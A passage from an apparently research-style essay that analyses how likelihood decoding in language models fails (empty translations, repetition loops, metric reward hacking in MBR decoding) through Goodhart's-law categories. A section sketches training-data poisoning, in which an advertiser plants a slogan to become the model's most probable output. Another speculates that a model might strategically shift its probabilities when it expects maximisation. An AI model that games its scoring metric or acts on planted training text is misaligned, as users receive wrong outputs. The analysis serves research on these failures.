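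Other results suggest that normalisation is a crude correction. Sountsov and Sarawagi found that it produced longer messages but reduced accuracy on short ones. Koehn and Knowles found that it improved the best score for five of their eight language pairs, but quality still fell with very wide beams. Some of the loss in quality may come from the search procedure, since *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* gained 0.9 BLEU with normalisation just by improving the stopping rule.

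A more serious weakness is that Stahlberg and Byrne's comparisons cover only 48.3% of their test set, because searches with length constraints took much longer and they gave up on any sentence that needed more than a day. Unconstrained exact search scored 27.2 on this subset but only 2.1 on the full set, so the subset leaves out most of the sentences where exact search does worst, which are probably the long ones. Yoshida and colleagues' exact results stop at 12 tokens, and nobody has shown that the most probable 40-token translation is good.

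Short sentences may also be less prone to length bias. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cost Murray and Chiang's uncorrected model less than 2 BLEU on sentences of up to ten words, but more than 20 on the whole test set. Yoshida and colleagues' examples suggest a reason. For a sentence about eight people whose bodies were never found, the best eight-token translation scored −8.33 and the best ten-token one scored −4.97, because eight tokens weren't enough for a complete sentence. In the bombing example, the 12-token translation scored −9.60, higher than the best outputs of six, eight and ten tokens. Apart from the empty output, only "Four people died" and perhaps other very short or odd-length outputs could have ranked above it.

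So likelihood doesn't fall by a fixed amount per token, and breaking off a short text in the middle can greatly lower its likelihood. On longer sentences, this penalty seems too weak to prevent short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, which rules out empty ones, many of the most likely translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long.

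*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, which compared decoding methods on tasks including translation and story generation, found that the length bias often attributed to beam search also varies between tasks. It even varies within translation. At width 10, the best reward per word in Murray and Chiang's experiments was 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, although the two models had the same design and learned from the same data. If the bias came only from adding up negative log-probabilities, we would expect the rewards to be more similar. The missing variable is better understood as length relative to what the model expects for a particular input, and no single correction can capture that.

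### Failures that length can't explain

Some bad outputs have a normal length. Yoshida and colleagues consider a translation model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion. The copy is about as long as a good translation, so dividing by length hardly affects the comparison. If a good translation loses 0.4 in log-probability per token, the copy becomes more probable than the translation at about 52 tokens.

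Normalisation can also promote repetitive text. If a good twenty-token text scores −8, adding forty tokens of repetition at −0.05 each lowers the total to −10 but raises the average from −0.40 to −0.17. The repetitive version therefore ranks below the original by the plain sum but above it after normalisation.

The likelihood trap is the best direct evidence against the missing-variable view, because it appeared in GPT-2 continuations that were all the same length.

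The objection therefore holds for the gradual shortening of translations, where controlling length removes nearly all of the harm from wider beams. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English results, a beam of 1,000 lowered the score by only about 1 BLEU with the length correction, compared with 21 without it. For open-ended text, quality still declines when length is fixed, so some other property of the most probable texts must make them bad.

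## Are repetition loops a causal failure?

Even at a fixed length, the most probable open-ended texts are bad, usually because they are repetitive. The causal variant seems more likely to explain repetition than the other failures.

### How a loop builds up

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which greedy decoding continues an article about a lunar crater. After one normal sentence, it writes "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then keeps repeating it. Greedy decoding favours predictable words, so it tends to write a generic sentence. Once that sentence is in the context, the model gives the same words a higher probability of appearing again. A second copy raises that probability further, and soon every word of the next copy is the most probable choice, so greedy decoding can't pick anything else.

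Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to this feedback in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. They also had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. In the table, the average probability per token is the inverse of the perplexity.

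| Text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |

Wider beams produced fewer loops, but largely because their outputs were shorter. At widths of 64 and above, the search returned empty outputs instead of loops.

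Xu and colleagues measured the feedback more systematically. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and strings of random tokens, and fed up to 100 copies of each sentence to a model trained on Wikipedia articles. After a single copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding writes.

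Xu and colleagues contrast this with human writing, where only 0.02% of the sentences in their Wikipedia data repeat the one before. But this difference doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong. A reader of "I love oranges. I love" would also expect "oranges" next. And if each token in a twelve-token sentence has a 50% chance of matching the corresponding token in the previous sentence, the whole sentence repeats only 0.024% of the time, even though greedy decoding could choose the matching token each time.

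Newer models still have the problem. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed up to 200 copies of sentences and other short texts to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, then checked whether a decoder could still leave the loop. With nucleus sampling restricted to the top 90% of the probability, it could not leave during the last ten copies for between 71% and 100% of the test texts. With sampling from all tokens, it always could. This test doesn't measure how often loops start. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote freely with default settings, it looped on 7% of prose prompts and 16% of prompts for structured text. Qwen3-4B looped on 0% and 21%.

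It isn't settled why the probability rises. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation: repetition in the training text and copying circuits inside the trained network. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, attend heavily to the most recent tokens. In a loop, those tokens are all copies.

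### Why reasoning models start to loop

Reasoning models loop much more than some of the ordinary chat models they come from. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on problems from a school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4%. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

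To study these errors, they trained small models on an artificial task. The model has to walk from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the first version, each step in the training examples moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner would walk straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

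But the right branch is hard to identify, while returning to the start is easy to learn. A model that can't tell the branches apart divides the 0.7 between them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start still has 0.3, so greedy decoding returns every time. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Their trained models behaved much like this and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for a random guess.

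In the second version, the training examples choose a branch at random and return to the start only after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same branches on each visit. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop. It entered its most visited branch 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases.

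Sampling at a positive temperature, which lets the decoder sometimes choose less probable tokens, reduced the 11.84 visits to about 2.1 and raised accuracy to about 99%. This worked because the learned probabilities were nearly right. In a variant of the first task in which the training examples sometimes tried wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 also reduced looping. But the model still gave the right branch too little probability, so the walks were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's and only 72.25% reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

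### The case for a causal failure

A language model learns from text written by people, so each earlier word is evidence of what the writer meant to do. When a decoder chose the word, that evidence can be misleading. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this as a confusion between observing an action and intervening.

Suppose an expert always knows which of two boxes contains a prize and opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the open box always contains the prize. If the model picks a box itself and treats that choice as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own choice as an intervention, which provides no evidence about where the prize is.

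The same mistake can produce repetition. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms, and an expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert without knowing the best arm starts with a 20% chance of pulling each. If it pulls arm 3 and counts this as the expert's choice, its chance of pulling arm 3 again rises to 40%, and after a second pull to 55%, ignoring any evidence from payouts. In two of three simulated runs, such a model settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these it pulled that arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model instead treated its past choices as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

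For text, the hidden fact could be that the writer is composing a chorus or filling in a form, where repetition is normal. Such texts can matter even when they are very rare, as an experiment by Pipis and colleagues shows. When they replaced one in 1,000 training examples with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued.

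Each round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in a normal example and 1 in a looping one. On the sixth arrival at the junction, a perfect predictor would assign a probability of about 78% to this being a looping example and about 0.84 to another return. If greedy decoding had made the five earlier returns, they would not be evidence of a looping example, and the correct probabilities would still be 0.1% for a looping example and 0.30 for another return.

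People often attribute the same behaviour to exposure bias. During training, the context is always human text, but during decoding it is the model's own output, which may contain errors. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a model on medical texts and tested it on other subjects. They compared the probabilities it gave to correct translations and to unrelated medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens, so after a wrong start the probabilities did little to bring the model back to the source.

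As the beam width increased from 1 to 50, the share of fluent but unrelated translations rose from 27% to 39%. With a training method that lets the model learn from its own translations, it rose only from 24% to 32%. Exposure bias therefore seems to explain part of the problem, at least on unfamiliar subjects, though Wang and Sennrich note that other researchers consider its importance overstated. Their experiment measured unrelated translations rather than loops.

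Exposure bias leaves a model with poor probabilities for contexts it never saw in training, which is model insufficiency in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The confusion between observing and intervening that Ortega and colleagues describe is a different fault, because it would remain even in a model with perfect probabilities. Only this confusion therefore supports a separate causal explanation.

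### The case against, at the level of whole texts

A search over whole texts doesn't intervene on anything, because the model would give a text the same likelihood whoever had written it. Chen and Wang's method shows this, since they supplied the repeated text themselves and computed the probability of every token in a single pass. The product of those probabilities is the chance that sampling continues a loop for ten more copies.

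Suppose each new ten-token sentence adds −10 to the log-probability, while a repeated one adds −4 for the second copy, −1 for the third and −0.2 for each copy after that. Five different sentences then total −50, and five copies of one sentence total −15.4. An exact search would choose the copies over the different sentences without changing either score.

Garrabrant's test, which replaces the action with sampling, leads to the same conclusion. If sampling happened to produce the five copies, they would have the same likelihood and be just as useless. The failure remains, so it isn't causal at this level.

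The loops also meet both conditions for the extremal variant. They are far more likely under the model than ordinary text, and they rarely appear in ordinary text. Their total probability in GPT-2 looks about right, since sampled passages ended in a loop about as often as human-written ones (0.22% and 0.28%), though the human repetitions may have been more sensible.

A perfect model could have the same problem. Suppose that one writer in a million who begins with a certain 20-token sentence repeats it until the passage reaches 200 tokens. If the sentence has the average per-token probability that GPT-2 assigned to human text, its log-probability is about −50, and the one-in-a-million chance of repeating it adds −14. To beat that total of −64, a 200-token passage without repetition would need an average probability of about 0.73 per token, nine times the average for human text. The perfect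 model's failure would be a change in regime, whereas the errors Pipis and colleagues found are model insufficiency.

### Does the causal explanation hold for single tokens?

Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time without comparing whole texts, and each choice changes the probabilities for the next token. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's example of windmills, which slow the wind they depend on. A repeated sentence raises the probability of another copy without making that copy more useful.

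The relation between probability and quality depends on where the context came from. In human text, a token with a probability of 0.99 usually completes a name or a set phrase and is nearly always a good choice, but in a loop produced by greedy decoding, tokens with the same probability are useless. Comparing the few loops that come from sampling with those from greedy decoding would be one way to check this. If the sampled loops were mostly choruses, tables and similar text, that would support a causal effect at this level.

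The difference disappears, though, if we fix the whole context as well as the probability, because the next token then completes exactly the same text. We could equally say that greedy decoding has moved into contexts unlike those in which probability tracked quality, which is extremal Goodhart again. The causal explanation adds how decoding reached those contexts.

Treating the model's own words as evidence is sometimes correct. If a perfect model samples whole texts this way, it produces exactly the mix of texts that people write. Treating the words as interventions could make a story less coherent, because its opening would no longer be evidence of what kind of story it is. Treating them as evidence causes errors when the decoder chooses words differently from a person, as greedy decoding does, or when the text has to fit facts that the model has no access to, such as the location of the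 prize. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the prompt provides most of the information the model needs. This might help explain why translations repeat themselves less than stories do, but the narrower range of good translations would also help explain it.

False evidence also explains poorly how loops start. The imitator in the slot-machine example repeated itself even though it sampled its actions, whereas GPT-2 almost never looped when it sampled. One arm pull is strong evidence about which arm is best, but one sentence is hardly any evidence that the writer is about to repeat it. Several copies have to appear first, and it takes maximisation to produce them.

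Experiments by Pipis and colleagues support this. In the first version of their task, a model that ignored everything except its current position would still loop, since 0.3 is more than 0.14. When they left out the looping training examples, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant, and greedy decoding still went back and forth. In the second version, the model's second choice of branch was the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits to the junction, far more than the roughly 20 to 25% expected by chance. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model couldn't have been reinforcing its own earlier selection.

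They also cut off one of OpenThinker's mathematics answers just before its final loop and had both models continue it with greedy decoding. All five of OpenThinker's continuations looped, and none of QwQ's five did. Both models had the same context, and OpenThinker had written everything in it after the problem, so false evidence alone can't explain the difference. This test used only one problem, but its result agrees with the gap between the two models across the whole contest.

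Loops begin when maximisation acts on a learning error or a predictable sentence, so it goes too far to call them causal in origin. The causal effect comes later, when the decoder's own repetitions make the next one more probable and the loop harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a "catalyst". The finished text is an extremal failure.

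## Why does the adversarial variant fit poorly?

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, who responds to the choice of proxy and whose actions cause the bad output. A model that repeats one sentence for a page, or answers with nothing, can look as if it is working against its user, but that appearance alone does not make the failure adversarial.

Such an agent is hard to find in ordinary decoding. The search procedure only looks for outputs that score well on the proxy. The model's training ends before the search begins, so the model gives the empty translation the same probability under a beam of five as under exact search. The people who wrote the training texts gain nothing from an empty translation, and the developers and users are worse off.

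The adversarial variant fits only slightly better if it doesn't require malice. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) includes failures that no agent intended, such as two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until a biology book was listed for tens of millions of dollars. In decoding, however, the model's probabilities depend on the search only through the text it passes back as context.

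Gao and colleagues left the adversarial variant out of their study for a different reason: their models were too weak for it. They define it as the policy (the model that writes the answers) actively manipulating the proxy, and they warn that their formulas may break down once models can do this. In their experiments, the policy could in principle manipulate the separate model that scores its answers. In likelihood decoding, a single model supplies the scores, and a short program with no learned parts chooses the output. Using a more capable model wouldn't make that program an agent, although the model itself might become one.

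### Can beam search count as the agent?

The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is the non-causal cobra effect, where an agent selects hard on a metric because the regulator rewards it for doing so. On this reading, the developer is the regulator and beam search is the agent, which returns a useless text and still gets the full reward for the text's likelihood.

Beam search has no goal except to maximize the score. An agent with a goal of its own may choose differently. In the caption example, the empty caption scored −1.61 and "The dog" scored −1.85. Someone who is paid by the score, but would give up 0.5 to see a dog mentioned, values "The dog" at −1.35 and chooses it. Exact search returns the empty caption, and so would a person who searched by hand and cared only about the score. Since swapping that person for the algorithm doesn't change the output, the searcher's goals don't explain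 it.

If we used the adversarial label anyway, we would still need the same evidence as before to work out whether the damage is extremal or regressional, because in a non-causal cobra effect it is one or the other. The label would also apply to anyone who sorts a list by score and takes the top entry, so it would no longer distinguish adversarial failures from other kinds.

### Are degenerate outputs adversarial examples?

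Strictly, an adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model produce a mistake. People also use the term loosely for any input that causes a mistake, even by accident. An empty translation might count in the loose sense, but likelihood only estimates how probable a text is, so it isn't clear what the model has got wrong. The distinction is easier to see when a decoder maximises a learned metric, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

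The usual method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The translation model samples a set of candidates, and the metric scores each candidate as if the others were correct translations. The decoder returns the candidate with the highest average score:

y* = the h in C that maximises (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, s), summed over s in S

Here x is the source sentence, C is the set of candidates, S is the set of texts to compare them with (often the same samples), and u is the metric.

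Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for errors that COMET, a widely used learned metric, fails to penalise. They drew 100 samples for each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German into English and half from English into German. In one case, a musician left his band in 1970 according to the source sentence, but decoding with COMET selected a translation with the year 1980. They found such errors even where most of the samples had the right number.

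They then used a program to check the numbers in all the chosen translations and reviewed the apparent errors by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers when the decoder maximised BLEU and 4.6% when it maximised chrF++, which measures overlap in words and characters. The rates were 7.2% and 16.6% with two versions of COMET.

To find out why, they made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the first COMET version's score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, while a similar change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. A wrong year therefore lowered a candidate's score very little, and a small advantage elsewhere could outweigh it.

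The translation with the wrong year turned up by chance among 100 random samples, without anyone designing it, and was selected because the metric had a blind spot. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that COMET may have seen too few such errors in training, which would be model insufficiency. They added about 61,000 artificial examples with wrong numbers and names to its training data, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They found the same weakness when they altered beam-search translations and compared them with human ones, so it isn't confined to unusual samples. It probably does less harm in ordinary use because beam search makes fewer such mistakes.

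*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested the method on a stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 128 samples per sentence. Decoding with a learned metric called MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656. Scores on another learned metric, XCOMET-XXL, also improved. However, when people rated the translations using a professional-style error scheme, decoding with any single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding across six language pairs, and in four cases it was significantly worse. Only one person rated each translation, so the individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern.

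In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, a seller says in Chinese that an order hasn't shipped yet. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation saying the item was out of stock. They suspect that a fluent mistake can be selected if it appears in many samples, because MetricX compares candidates with each other and not with the source.

Kovacs and colleagues call the problem reward hacking and suggest that it might be better to view it as an adversarial learning problem. One method they mention is generative adversarial training, in which a second model learns to produce outputs that fool the first. That would add an opponent on purpose to make the metric more robust, which doesn't imply that the original failure involved one.

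Averaging the candidates' ranks across several metrics worked better, and the best such combination significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues think this is because different metrics overrate different bad translations. An opponent who knew about the combination could look for a translation that all the metrics overrate, but selection from 128 samples can find one only if the samples happen to include it.

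Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, describe the risk as unintentionally "gaming the metric". When they used COMET to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. The fall in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, found that decoding with BLEURT produced translations with lower BLEU scores that people still rated significantly higher than beam-search outputs.

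This earlier success also counts against treating the search as an adversary. Essentially the same procedure helped in Freitag and colleagues' study but not in Kovacs and colleagues'. Kovacs and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that greedy translations have become so fluent that a metric has less to improve and its errors matter more.

Training a translation model on a metric comes closer to the adversarial variant, and to a cobra effect in particular, than beam search does, because the model's behaviour responds to the choice of proxy. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that gaps in MetricX lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. But unless the translation model had some other goal, it would still only be optimising the metric it was given.

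### What if someone plants the text?

A second agent could enter through the training data. Suppose that an advertiser adds a slogan to a training set of 4.5 million sentence pairs as the translation of 600 randomly chosen sentences, or one pair in 7,500. For the English sentence that Yan and colleagues examined, the empty translation had a probability of about one in 8,400 and the best full translation one in 25,000. If the model learns the slogan's rate and applies it to every sentence, the slogan becomes the most probable output for that sentence. Exact search would return it every time, although sampling would return it only once in 7,500 draws.

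This would be adversarial Goodhart, because the advertiser has a goal that the developer doesn't share and uses one fixed slogan to exploit the decoder's search for the single most probable text. A hundred different slogans with six copies each would together be just as common in samples, but none of them would be the mode. The attack works only against a very strong search, because a narrow beam would drop the slogan at the first token. To affect ordinary beam search, the advertiser would have to plant far more copies or tie the slogan to a particular kind of sentence.

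Manheim calls planting false evidence in training data "input spoofing" and lists it separately from adversarial optimisation, in which an opponent selects cases that the victim's model handles badly. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers both. Manheim also describes input filtering, where the opponent hides true evidence. For example, a rival could make a bad translation the mode by deleting the most common good ones from the training data, without planting anything.

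The planted slogan is a low-entropy distractor, like the copied source sentences that Ott and colleagues found in real training data. If the copies and the slogan were equally common, they would have the same effect on the model's probabilities and on the search. Only the slogan was planted to exploit the decoder, and we would have to find out where the text came from and why to know this, because no measurement of likelihood or quality could reveal it.

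Even text that someone planted for gain might not make the failure adversarial. Suppose a spammer fills web pages with one phrase to raise the pages' search rank, and a language model later learns the phrase so well that it becomes the model's most probable output. The spammer was exploiting the search engine's proxy, not the decoder's, so the decoding failure is a side effect.

In the advertiser's case, the failure would also be extremal. There is a change in regime because the slogan is more probable than any good translation. The adversarial label explains how the slogan became so probable.

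### Is the category itself too broad?

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes two objections related to the overlap between the two labels. The adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and its definition refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. By the time of the post, its author was less worried about the mixed definitions and thought the adversarial category worth keeping, but still wanted to subdivide it.

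One of the post's examples closely resembles the empty translation. A programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without a penalty if the agent left the room. Most of what happened inside earned negative rewards, so the agent learned to leave at once. A translation also loses score with every token, and the end marker stops the losses. (The analogy isn't exact, because the end marker has a cost of its own.)

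Manheim and Garrabrant's requirement that the agent's goals differ from the regulator's doesn't by itself exclude beam search, which maximises likelihood while the developer wants good text. It excludes beam search only if the agent must also have a goal that the developer didn't supply as the proxy. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a badly designed reward would be enough to make a failure adversarial. Empty translations would then qualify, as would most failures in which a system optimises the wrong measure, however simple the system, and the adversarial variant would absorb the other three.

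In a reply to the post, Manheim says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination. His paper gives an example. A victim picks the option with the highest measured value, but some options are measured more noisily than others. An opponent who can see this fills the pool with poor options that have noisy measurements, and the victim picks one of them. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where wrong reasoning steps had noisier scores, except that there the noise was simply a property of the scorer.

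### What would have to change about the model?

For an ordinary decoding failure to be adversarial without any outsider, the model would have to be the second agent. It would need a goal beyond predicting text and some understanding that a decoder will look for its most probable output. It would then have to shift its probabilities so that this output served that goal.

Demski and Garrabrant's warning that a rich enough search will find adversarial strategies applies more to training than to beam search. Beam search looks through texts, whereas training looks through possible parameter settings, some of which might make the model behave like an agent. Training only on a fixed collection of text is unlikely to produce such a strategy, because the decoder's choices never affect what the model learns. They do affect it in reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

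Ordinary tests of predictive accuracy might not detect the strategy, since a tiny shift in probability can change the mode. A better test would tell the model in some prompts that the decoder will sample and in others that it will maximise, then compare the model's most probable outputs. A difference wouldn't prove that the model had a strategy, but it would be a reason to look for one, especially if the outputs for the maximisation prompts all served the same purpose.

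Gao and colleagues were writing about models based on GPT-3. Current models are far more capable, so a lack of capability alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss adversarial behavior. But empty modes were already common in the translation models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested in 2019. Those models had learned only to translate, and we can explain their empty modes without assuming that they had a strategy.

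## What do the remedies that work show about the cause?

Garrabrant pairs each variant of Goodhart's law with a mitigation, so each diagnosis predicts which changes to a decoder should help.

For a regressional failure, he advises taking the option with the highest proxy value anyway, since it is still the best guess, and looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. In decoding, taking the highest value means exact search, which gave far worse translations than beam search, while changing the proxy has worked much better.

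The advice for a causal failure is to choose among options by their proxy values instead of acting to raise those values. Exact search does roughly this, since it compares whole texts. If building texts token by token caused the empty translations, exact search should return fewer of them than beam search, but it returns far more.

A regulator can counter an adversarial failure by keeping the proxy secret, but ordinary decoding has no adversary to keep it from. Garrabrant also mentions choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that an adversary has no room to interfere, though he warns that this isn't a good plan. Exact search for the most likely output comes close to this strategy, and it returns empty text.

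For an extremal failure, he recommends an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it comes from a very different domain. The two methods he names are regularisation, which here means subtracting a penalty from the score, and quantilisation, which picks at random from the best options. Several successful decoders resemble one of these methods, but the resemblance is partly superficial.

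### Quantilisation and trimmed sampling

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution that people already trust. It ranks the possible outputs by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws from what remains. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines the threshold as the lowest proxy value that at most a fraction q of draws exceed, and the outputs that pass keep their relative probabilities. With a language model as the base distribution and q = 1%, we could approximate this by sampling 1,000 translations and picking one of the ten most likely at random.

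A quantiliser samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. If the proxy overrates outputs by c on average under the base distribution, the quantiliser's expected overestimate is at most c/q. It reaches that bound when all the error lies in the top fraction.

The empty translation is close to that worst case, because it often ranks first. If it is the mode with a probability of one in 12,000, as in Shi and colleagues' model, a quantiliser with q = 1% returns it about once in 120 draws, and one with q = 0.1% about once in 12. If q is below one in 12,000, the quantiliser always returns the empty translation. So quantilisation limits the harm, but it produces the empty output more often than plain sampling does.

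Most practical samplers instead trim the candidate tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Locally typical sampling uses each token's surprisal, which is its negative log-probability and is high for unlikely tokens. It computes the average surprisal of the next token, known as the entropy, and keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to that average until their combined probability reaches a threshold. All three methods then rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.

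The table shows how often some of these methods return each caption for the cat photograph from the opening example, as a percentage of draws.

| Caption | Plain sampling | Quantiliser, q = 50% | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 20.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cat | 19.3 | 38.5 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| The cat | 18.0 | 21.5 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| The dog | 15.8 | 0 | 26.3 | 19.7 |
| A dog | 15.8 | 0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
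| The bird | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The quantiliser doubles the share of empty captions, while both token-level methods eliminate them. Locally typical sampling with a share of 80% gives the same result as nucleus sampling here. The empty caption is the most probable whole output, but it begins with the least probable first token, so token-by-token sampling rules it out at the first step.

Trimming therefore doesn't prevent extremely likely outputs. Nucleus sampling at 90% can multiply an output's probability by up to 1/0.9 at every token, which allows a factor of about 8 over 20 tokens and more than a billion over 200. Trimming also doesn't remove text that is predictable at every step, because once a loop has locked in and the next repeated token has a probability of 0.99, all these methods keep that token.

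Yoshida and colleagues say that top-k and nucleus sampling protect against a different fault, the many slightly bad outputs a model produces when we sample from it freely. The benefit of trimming is evidence that improbable tokens are often bad. Sampling itself, more than trimming, protects these decoders from a bad mode.

Selective sampling discarded the most likely texts, which made it the most direct attempt to avoid extreme likelihood. Its poor ratings are some evidence against the extremal diagnosis. A quantiliser would avoid using a single cutoff for every prompt, but it would also need an upper cutoff to exclude the mode.

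### Beam search as a penalised search

Beam search might seem to work simply because it fails to reach the extreme. Meister and colleagues looked for a more specific explanation by asking which score beam search maximises exactly. They considered scores of the form

log p(y | x) − λR(y)

where R is a penalty and λ is its weight. For greedy decoding, the penalty compares each token's surprisal, uₜ, with the lowest surprisal available at that step:

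R(y) = Σₜ (uₜ − lowest available uₜ)²

In the caption example, "The cat" has no penalty because both of its words are the most probable at their steps. "A cat" has a penalty of 0.06 and the empty caption has one of 0.66. When λ is below about 0.064, exact search still returns the empty caption. Between 0.064 and about 1.06 it returns "A cat", and above that it returns "The cat", the greedy choice. Meister and colleagues prove that the best output under this score becomes the greedy one as λ grows without limit. Applying a similar penalty to sets of partial outputs gives beam search.

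The proof alone explains little, since an unlimited penalty on anything but the locally best choice obviously forces a search to make that choice. Meister and colleagues make the more interesting claim that the penalty favours text that spreads its information evenly. Psycholinguists have proposed that speakers prefer such language. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", for instance, the optional "that" signals the start of a clause, so the next word conveys less information.

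To test this, Meister and colleagues tried four other penalties:

- the variance of the surprisals
- the squared differences between neighbouring surprisals
- the largest single surprisal
- the sum of the squared surprisals

They tuned the weights on separate data and ran wide beam searches with two translation models. The table gives BLEU scores for 1,000 English sentences translated into French. The last row takes the best penalised score at each width, so it doesn't describe a single method.

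| Score | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likelihood alone | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| likelihood divided by length | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| best penalised likelihood | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.48 | 36.35 |

With a penalty, the large loss in quality at beam width 500 almost disappears. Exact search with the greedy penalty also approaches the quality of the best ordinary beam search as λ increases. So a thorough search can return good translations if the score is right.

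The evidence that evenness is the explanation is weaker. The penalties on variance and on differences between neighbouring surprisals target unevenness most directly, but they performed worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because these penalties don't also penalise high surprisal. They found a strong correlation between even surprisals and BLEU as they changed λ, but a low λ also produces empty and truncated translations, which could account for much of the correlation.

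A simpler explanation is that the successful penalties lower the score of an output that contains even one very improbable step. The empty translation in Shi and colleagues' example has a surprisal of 9.41. A good 25-token translation with a surprisal of 0.40 per token has a total of 10.0, so the empty one scores better on likelihood alone. But the sum of squared surprisals is 88.5 for the empty translation and only 4 for the good one, so penalizing that sum with a weight of 0.01 is enough to reverse the ranking.

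Dividing by length doesn't measure evenness, but at width 500 it achieved about 94% of the improvement that the best penalty did. For these translations, the experiment fits a missing length variable about as well as a preference for evenness, though length alone can't explain the penalties' small further advantage.

They would probably not help against loops. Once a loop has formed, every token has a surprisal near zero, so the text is very even. In the earlier example comparing five copies of a sentence with five different sentences, the copies have lower surprisals after the first sentence, so a penalty on squared surprisal would favour them even more strongly than likelihood does.

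### Minimum Bayes risk as a change of proxy

Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores a candidate by its similarity to the model's other samples, so an empty translation gets a low score no matter how likely it is.

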